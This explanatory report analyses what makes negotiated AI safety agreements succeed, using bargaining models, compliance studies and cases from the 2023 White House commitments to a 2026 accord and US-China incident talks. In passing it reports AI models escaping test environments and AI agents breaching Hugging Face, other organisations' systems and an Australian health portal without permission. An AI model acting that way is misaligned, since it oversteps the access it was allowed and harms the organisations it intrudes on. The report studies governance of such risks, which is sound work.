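# Which features of negotiated AI safety agreements predict whether they succeed

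## What is an AI safety agreement, and what counts as success?

An AI safety agreement is a negotiated text in which two or more companies or governments accept shared rules or practices to reduce risks from artificial intelligence. Some risks come from misuse, such as a criminal using a chatbot to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Others come from AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. Most agreements concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which only a few companies can build.

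AI safety agreements have multiplied since 2023, when leading companies gave the White House a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and the United States and China have a dialogue of their own. The people who draft these agreements decide who signs, what outsiders may check, what happens to a party that cheats, whether a third party mediates, when to close the deal and how to revise it later. Whether any of these choices makes success more likely depends a good deal on which of several meanings of "success" is used.

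### Who signs, and how firmly

Agreements fall into four kinds according to who signs them.

Companies sign some AI safety agreements with each other. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as its director told a congressional subcommittee (Meserole 2026). According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all its member firms have signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models (such as "jailbreaks", inputs that get around a model's safeguards), attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

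Companies also make safety agreements with governments. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Trump administration early versions of their models so that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation can assess them before public release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

Governments sign AI safety agreements with each other. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration, for example, had 28 signatories and focused on AI safety and equitable access, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk.

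Finally, there are mixed codes, which public authorities, companies and outside experts work out together. In the European Union, for example, independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies choose whether to sign it, and the European Commission accepts following the code as a way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

These examples also differ in how firmly they bind. A declaration like Bletchley is the loosest kind, in which the signatories state shared aims. The Forum's agreement is somewhat firmer because it sets up a working channel with legal protections, though each member still decides what to put into it. Agreements on testing before release are more specific, with a named evaluator and a set time for the testing. The European code is voluntary to join but relies on binding law. Binding treaties are the firmest, such as the one under which Washington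 and Moscow eliminated their ground-launched intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

A binding agreement is not necessarily stronger than an informal one. Kalfagianni and Young (2022), in *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA*, reviewed 147 journal articles and found that analysts weigh a trade-off between binding agreements with weak provisions and informal ones that have stronger provisions and avoid the politics of ratification.

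### Why rivals need an agreement at all

A numerical example helps show why companies that want safer AI don't each just test more. Suppose two companies, A and B, are considering shared testing. Each would let the other probe its models for dangerous flaws, and would hold back a release until it had fixed them. This would take time and show a competitor where the weak spots are. But a bad accident at either company would hurt both, by driving away customers and angering regulators. In this example, the companies value the four possible outcomes as follows, in points per year.

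| | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A skips testing** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both companies prefer shared testing (3 points each) to no testing (1 each). But A does better by skipping tests whatever B does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if B tests and 1 instead of 0 if B skips. The same is true for B, so, left alone, both skip testing and get 1 point each. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. The numbers are invented, but any numbers ranked in the same order give the same result.

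The companies could also agree to an uneven split. They have to settle whose staff run the tests, how deep the access goes and whose launch waits. Suppose that by adjusting these terms they can divide the 6 points of joint benefit however they like. Neither will accept less than the 1 point it gets without a deal, so A's share has to be between 1 and 5. This interval is the bargaining range, the set of possible deals that every party prefers to having no deal. If testing became so expensive that the joint benefit fell to 2 points, the range would vanish, and even skilled negotiators could not reach an agreement.

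### Reaching a deal and keeping it

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that almost every attempt at cooperation between states involves two problems in sequence. The parties first bargain over which deal to adopt, and then they have to enforce it, because each still gains by cheating. Reaching an agreement and keeping it are therefore separate outcomes, and what helps with one can hurt the other.

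Fearon's model makes this precise, and it fits the two companies well enough. Take keeping first. A company that cheats collects 5 points a year until its rival notices, after which cooperation ends for good and both fall back to 1. Write *r* for the yearly rate at which a company discounts the future, and Δ for the time it takes the other side to detect cheating and respond. In the terms of the table, a company will stick to a deal that gives it *z* points if

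*r* × Δ ≤ ln[(5 − 1) / (5 − *z*)].

For an even deal (*z* = 3), the right-hand side is about 0.69. For a company that gets the smaller share of a 4–2 split, it is only about 0.29, so lopsided deals need faster detection.

Suppose that, in trying to reach an agreement, each company holds out for the 4–2 split in its own favour. Fearon treats this as a war of attrition, in which both sides lose out every month without a deal and the first to give in gets the worse deal. With these numbers, the expected wait is 1/*r* years if neither company gives in at the start. The results for an impatient pair of companies and a patient pair are shown below.

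| Yearly discount rate | Longest detection time an even deal survives | Longest detection time a 4–2 deal survives | Expected delay in bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 months | 7 months | 2 years |
| 10% | 6.9 years | 2.9 years | 10 years |

Patience makes a deal much easier to keep, because the parties care more about losing future cooperation. It also makes the deal slower to reach, because better terms are more worth holding out for when they will last. The ten years is not a forecast, because the model allows only two possible deals, and Fearon acknowledges that real negotiators can usually compromise in many more ways. The direction of the effect matters more, and it conflicts with the older view that a long future simply favours cooperation.

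OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated a deal very close to the example in 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described talks on a legally binding agreement that would let each company stress-test the other's commercial models, with neither keeping the data it collected. The Information first reported the talks in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Two days after Rai's article, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote on an investment site that the companies had dropped the deal at the contract stage, and blamed a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. An investment column about one failed contract is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Talks can collapse because no terms suit both sides or because each side holds out for better ones, and these are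 hard for outsiders to tell apart.

### Compliance, effectiveness and depth

Once the parties sign an agreement, its success can be judged by compliance or by effectiveness. Compliance means the parties do what the text requires. Effectiveness is how much the agreement changes behaviour or risk compared with what would have happened without it.

*Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) uses whaling to show that governments can comply with an agreement that has almost no effect. For most of the history of the whaling treaties, governments set the total catch quota at roughly what the industry wanted to catch anyway, so the quotas changed almost nothing. Compliance was nearly perfect on the reported figures, though evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its own. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states met many of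 their environmental obligations perfectly because their factories had stopped running.

Speed limits show the opposite pattern, because most drivers break them but some still drive slower than they would without a limit. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles per hour rose from 2% to 5% within months. Raustiala argues more generally that a compliance rate means little until someone has estimated what the parties would have done without the rule.

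The success of the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is hard to judge. In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* announced that member firms had successfully shared the information the agreement covers, and that this had helped them make their models safer. This is encouraging, but the Forum was reporting on its own project and gave no figures. The sharing is voluntary, so it is not clear what would count as a violation. And the Forum had already been helping Anthropic's researchers notify their counterparts at other firms about jailbreaks, so we can't tell how much more the companies share because of the agreement.

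In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make the best-known argument along these lines. They challenge scholars they call the managerial school, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. These scholars had observed that states mostly comply with treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. They concluded that breaches usually come from ambiguous wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and should be addressed with help and openness rather than sanctions.

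Downs and colleagues accepted the observation but rejected the conclusion. They compared the reasoning to that of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts in two districts, finds equally few in both, and decides that the district which cut rehearsals by 75% has lost nothing. But that district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties, and few will spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

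An agreement's depth is how far it requires parties to depart from what they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues argued that deeper agreements need stronger punishment because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal. In their model of two countries with 100% tariffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of endless retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37%.

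Downs and colleagues examined how much treaties with few enforcement provisions had demanded. The SALT II arms treaty left room for total nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%. Most of the reduction in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Neither case is conclusive. For example, chemical producers may have cut early because they expected a treaty. Downs and colleagues also conceded that the later treaties on intermediate-range and strategic nuclear weapons made deep cuts without enforcement provisions. They replied that the baseline for those treaties is the behaviour of a Soviet system that no longer existed. That's a fair reply, but it shows how much the argument depends on the choice of baseline. The argument establishes that a high compliance rate alone can't show that enforcement is unnecessary, but it doesn't prove that enforcement is necessary.

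The 2026 Accord may be an AI example of shallow terms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the six companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. It also reports that the text creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding. How shallow the terms are depends on how much of this the companies would have done without the Accord.

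ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that weeks later OpenAI gave four outside assessors deep access to its systems and said this supported its commitments under the Accord. Although this looks like compliance, OpenAI might well have signed the assessors without the Accord, perhaps with less access. It pointed to years of earlier work with outside evaluators, and it was under heavy pressure after its AI agents had breached the company Hugging Face. The Accord's effect is only the difference between what OpenAI did and what it would have done without the Accord.

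### What it means for a feature to predict success

A feature predicts success if agreements with it succeed more often than agreements without it. This correlation can be useful to a negotiator, but it doesn't mean that adding the feature to a new agreement would improve its chances.

The main reason is the selection effect, a misleading correlation that arises because parties choose which agreements to join and which terms to write. For example, if only companies with nothing to hide agree to inspections, inspected agreements will have excellent compliance records even if the inspectors never find anything. If parties instead demand inspections mainly when they distrust each other, inspections will appear in the most troubled agreements and look ineffective.

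Real treaties can look more or less effective than they are, depending on which governments join. Raustiala notes that governments often stay out of demanding rules until they are ready to comply, which makes the rules look more effective. The opposite may have happened with the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which evaluations associate with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic reward, knowing that they will face little penalty for violations.

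Selection bias begins before anyone signs an agreement. Fearon points out that parties who expect every deal to be unenforceable have no reason to negotiate seriously. Outsiders therefore mostly observe talks where enforcement looked manageable, so bargaining over terms will seem a bigger obstacle than enforcement. A list of signed agreements is narrower still, because it omits talks that produced no agreement. If Ehsan is right about the testing deal between OpenAI and Anthropic, it will never appear in a table of compliance rates.

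There are also few cases to study. Suppose there were eight comparable AI agreements, that the parties kept five of them, and that four of the eight provided for inspections. Even if inspections made no difference, there would be a 1 in 14 chance that the parties had kept all four of the inspected agreements. If researchers tested ten such irrelevant features, each present in four agreements, the chance that at least one would show a perfect record is about one in two. Larger collections of treaties, ceasefires and industry codes ease this problem, but they require comparing AI with subjects as different as whaling and tariffs. Researchers who use them may also be tempted to classify agreements by their wording, although, as Kalfagianni and Young observe, the rules in use often differ significantly from the rules on paper.

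The same feature can also predict success by one measure and failure by another. To reach consensus on a plan to protect the sea, Mediterranean governments removed any meaningful restriction on dumping and left out any means of enforcement, Downs and colleagues write. The vague, undemanding terms got the plan adopted, but pollution kept rising, and states and fishing crews widely ignored a related European ban on long drift nets. Those terms would look helpful in a study that counted signatures but would look like a failure in one that measured water quality.

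## Which safety promises have AI companies kept?

AI companies made their first big set of written safety promises to a government in 2023. Outsiders have since had time to check whether the companies kept them, and some later promises also have a track record. But most of the evidence comes from what the companies publish, which limits how much it can show.

### The White House commitments of 2023

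In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments, and the text included no penalty for breaking them.

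*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check. It splits the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on an excerpt from their text. For example, the companies had promised to empower their "trust and safety" teams. A company earned a point for this if it identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

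The researchers looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole group discussed any disagreements. The two scorers initially agreed 76% of the time. About half the final scores were a yes, so even two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

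Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores also varied a lot between commitments.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can identify them | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' capabilities, limitations and risks | 7 | 64% |
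| Do research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share safety information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find dangerous flaws ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Keep model weights secure | 3 | 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model. Wang and colleagues give the average score for weight security as 17% in their summary but 23% in their detailed results. The figures differ because Palantir is among eleven companies with a score of zero in the summary but meets all three indicators in the detailed results. Weight security has the lowest average of any commitment on either figure.

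Companies may well do more to protect their weights than they publish, since describing exactly who can reach the weights, and how, would help a thief. This is an example of the transparency-security trade-off, in which information good enough to reveal cheating may also expose secrets that a rival can use. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators, so the others could probably say more than they do.

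A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything.

The scores can also be too generous. Half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, yet they received full scores for marking such content. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave a company credit for a helpful step even if it did something else that worked against that step. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

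Wang and colleagues deliberately ignored leaks and press reports, so each company had considerable control over its own score. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but a yes-or-no question about whether a company does red-teaming can't detect rushed testing. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published in July 2024, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of the model GPT-4o in a week. One whistleblower said that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch.

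Vague wording made some promises easy to keep. The companies had promised to reward outsiders who reported weaknesses in their systems. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that a reward scheme could exclude many of the problems with a company's models and still arguably comply. At the time, the schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks.

The companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues doubt that the two extra months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. They suggest that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better.

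The scores of individual companies support that explanation. The six top scorers are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body whose information-sharing agreement was described earlier, and all six signed in July 2023. The only other company in the July group was Inflection, which scored 37%, below the average for the September group. So the early signatories' lead comes entirely from the Forum members. Inflection is an odd test case because two of its founders and most of its staff left for Microsoft in March 2024, but it is the only company we can use to separate the effect of signing early from the effect of being a large frontier developer.

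None of these scores measures whether the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, but they had a commercial reason to do so. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, many of the commitments covered things the companies were probably going to work on anyway.

The 2024 US election could have been a better test, because it removed the administration that had asked for the promises. FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would stick to them. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position hadn't changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and several others replied with general statements about working with government. Nobody formally cancelled the commitments, even after President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. But Wang and colleagues'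 scores stop three weeks before Trump took office, so they can't show whether the companies did less after the change of administration.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that is much easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework by 10 February 2025, explaining how it tests for severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model reached that level. The UK government announced that, in the extreme case, the companies would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't reduce the risks sufficiently.

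According to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, ten of the original 16 companies had published a framework by early 2025, though xAI's was only a draft. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

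The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, used a stricter standard. It concluded that ten of the 16 companies had not fulfilled every part of the promise, including Meta and xAI, although both had published something. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

Four more companies had signed by then: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. By May 2025, 12 companies had published a framework, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). That number seems not to have changed by November, when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had still not published one.

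The deadline probably made a difference. More than half of the frameworks came out in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and METR's early list already included nearly all of them. So a cluster of companies published around the time they had promised to, with no threat of a penalty, and almost no others did afterward. Some of them might have written a framework eventually anyway, but they would be unlikely to have all picked the same few weeks by chance.

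Publishing a framework is the easy part of the promise, however. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores were low. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may be natural in such a young field, but they found many commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, have committed to outside reviews of whether they follow their frameworks.

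The promise to hold back a dangerous model matters most, and outsiders have the least evidence about it. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports. The Seoul commitments call for this kind of behaviour, but OpenAI was also facing public anger over hacking by its AI agents at the time, so it's hard to credit the commitments for the halt.

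### Testing by government institutes

Four major AI developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Compliance improved once the companies signed more formal documents. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. Wang and colleagues credited only these two of the 16 White House signatories with sharing information with the government. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. These reports, which came from the testers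 rather than the companies, show that both companies provided the promised access at least once.

The American institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which made its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

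More companies now have testing agreements, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies are keeping them. Leading AI companies met officials at the White House in August to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government wasn't publishing those rules and that smaller labs were unhappy about this. There may be good reasons for secrecy, since companies can prepare more easily for a published test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether companies follow the rules.

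### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks. The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, and its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, explain how to meet these duties.

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and went well beyond the AI Act.

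Meta is still bound by the Act after refusing to sign the code, but it loses the advantages of signing. The Commission has said that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty, because it will mainly check whether they follow the code. Other developers must show that they comply in some other way, and can expect more requests for information. The Act allows the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

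Legal backing seems to have changed which companies took part. Mistral missed the Seoul deadline but signed the European code, which also requires a safety framework for the most capable models. Meta met the Seoul deadline but did not sign the code. Mistral, which is French, could hardly avoid European law, while Meta may have thought that signing would restrict it more than the Act itself does. These are only two companies, but they suggest that a legal incentive can bring in a company that failed to keep a purely voluntary promise and deter one that kept it.

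### The White House Accord of 2026

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pitched the idea to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted the text himself. A company is unlikely to write many painful demands into an agreement that is supposed to restrain it.

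The Accord takes up about a page. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it, including the four layers of control that each company is supposed to have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also make sure that models don't hack into other systems.
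2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of the above.

Recent incidents prompted the line about hacking. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models had got out of test environments, and Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

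The Accord contains no penalties and names nobody to enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't set up a common auditor or specify how to test a model. Instead, the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Even this may break antitrust law, because the companies are competitors. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" AI development.

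Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies were among the first to sign the 2023 commitments and scored well above average on them, so a missing signature isn't a reliable sign that a company has poor safety practices.

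Trump said at the signing that he would appoint someone to oversee the agreement. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force of senior officials led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it commissioned a report on AI risks (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). One of its vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, runs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers. A company would therefore run some legal risk if it falsely announced an audit, but probably not if it openly skipped the audit.

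The original text had no dates. The task force met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House then announced deadlines, as Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The table below lists the five steps as set out in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and adds what an outsider could realistically check.

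| Deadline | Step | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Very little, since most of the companies already have safety staff |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company publishes it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself |
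| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether the committee met, if the company reports it |

None of these deadlines had arrived by 6 December 2026, when Stan wrote, so there is no compliance record yet. Hiring an auditor is probably the most demanding step, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone had audited it.

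Full compliance in January would be weak evidence that the agreement worked, because some of the companies were already doing some of these things or had already promised to, according to AP. The companies that had no auditor before September would provide better evidence.

### State laws that turn promises into duties

The Accord's signatories wrote that it might make sense "over time" to turn their commitments into law. Three states have already turned similar promises into law.

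California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, overlaps heavily with the Seoul commitments. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require frontier developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Fines for a first violation go up to $1 million.

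Illinois is the first state to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audit requirement begins in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Crowell & Moring report that California enacted a process for validating AI auditors in October 2026. This could fill a gap in the Accord, which lets each company decide who counts as an independent auditor.

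Under the Seoul commitments, Inflection and Mistral could miss the 2025 deadline for publishing a framework and receive only a bad grade from a watchdog. In California and New York, a large developer that fails to publish one is breaking the law.

The fines are small, though. Even for the smallest company New York's law covers, a $1 million fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue. A European fine for the same company could be at least 15 times as large.

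Companies still write the frameworks themselves. If a framework is as vague as the ones Stelling and colleagues reviewed, a prosecutor will struggle to prove that a company broke it. Legal duties could make the frameworks vaguer, because they give lawyers a reason to remove any specific promise the company might later break. Annual audits like those in Illinois may help, but auditors also need a clear standard.

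### What the cases have in common

The table below compares the five agreements and the state laws.

| Case | Specificity | Deadline | Outside check | Legal backing | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Mostly vague | None | None | None | Companies averaged 53% on public evidence at the end of 2024 |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Clear about publishing a framework, loose about its contents | February 2025 | None, but anyone can look for the document | None at first; some states now require frameworks | 12 of 20 companies had published by November 2025 |
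| Testing by US and UK institutes (since 2023) | A named tester, before release | Each new release | The institute does the testing | None | Slow start in the UK, then published tests of at least two models |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Detailed | Set by the AI Act, with fines from August 2026 | European Commission | AI Act | Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused |
| White House Accord (2026) | Four layers, no technical standards | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An auditor that the company chooses | None | Deadlines not yet reached |
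| California, New York and Illinois laws | Clear about publishing and reporting, loose about what frameworks contain | In force at various dates from 2026 to 2028 | State authorities, plus auditors in Illinois | Fines | Too early to tell |

These cases don't establish that specific promises with deadlines work better than vague ones without, although the Seoul frameworks fit that pattern. The outcomes in the last column aren't comparable, because publishing one document is a much smaller task than satisfying 30 indicators. The features also tend to occur together. The Seoul promise was specific, had a deadline and was easy for outsiders to check, and there is no way to tell from one case which of these mattered. The agreement and laws backed by fines are also the newest, so the AI cases provide almost no evidence yet on whether penalties help.

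Even a few cases can disprove sweeping claims. The Seoul record shows that rival companies will sometimes keep a promise even when there is no penalty for breaking it, at least when keeping it takes little effort. It also shows that a clear promise with a public deadline doesn't make every company comply. Eight of the 20 signatories missed the deadline and had still published nothing that qualified nine months later.

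The cases also aren't independent, because many of the same companies appear in them. This makes it harder to compare agreements but lets us compare companies. Ten companies signed both the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments. Seven of them had a framework on METR's early 2025 list, and those seven averaged 70% on Wang and colleagues' indicators for the White House commitments. The other three (IBM, Inflection and Nvidia) averaged 47%. So the companies that kept the Seoul promise to publish a framework also tended to have a better record on the White House commitments, even though the two texts had very different terms.

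Ten companies is a tiny sample, and Cohere doesn't fit the pattern, since it published a framework but scored only 43%. Companies that publish a lot about safety will also do well on both measures, whatever they do in private. Still, if the pattern is real, part of an agreement's apparent success comes from who signed it. An agreement limited to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have a good compliance record even if its terms were badly written.

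## What have governments agreed with each other about AI?

Governments have promised each other less about AI than companies have promised governments. The United States and China matter most because their companies build most of the frontier models. Since 2024 the two governments have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans in charge of some military decisions. They have not agreed to limit the AI that their companies develop. Larger groups of countries have mostly not agreed to such limits either.

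### The first talks, 2024 to May 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first formal talks on AI. President Biden and President Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks six months earlier, committing only to hold them. The two sides issued no joint statement afterwards. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two sides didn't hold a second round before Biden left office.

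Biden and Xi agreed on one point of substance when they met in Lima in November 2024, though neither signed anything. The White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and an official Chinese summary echoed this, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

The promise was shallow, at least for the United States, which had already declared in its 2022 nuclear policy review that humans would stay involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons. China's compliance is very hard to judge from outside because it hasn't formally disclosed its arsenal. Still, China had long resisted any talks on nuclear arms, so even a shallow statement was unusual. Progress since then has been slow. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that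 when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in China two years later, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

Trump and Xi revived the AI talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. The governments did not set a public deadline for the dialogue until September.

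### The dialogue and the incident channel

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The ministry presumably meant the first in a new series, which suggests that little remained of the earlier talks in Geneva.

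The two governments published the results of the summit separately. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which nearly match. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a further exchange by or in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still calls it AI. The name matters little, but if the governments can publish different accounts of such a simple point, they could also do so for a harder one.

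The American text does not define an incident (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, specialists described what the two governments would have to settle before the channel could work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger for using it to be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet systems in either country without permission. Australia has already reported a similar incident, saying that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

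According to Triolo, each government would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other, and they would probably need technical staff to handle the alerts. In the United States, only some states have part of such a reporting system, and they generally give companies several days to report. The Chinese government would want to know much sooner if an AI agent were attacking a Chinese hospital.

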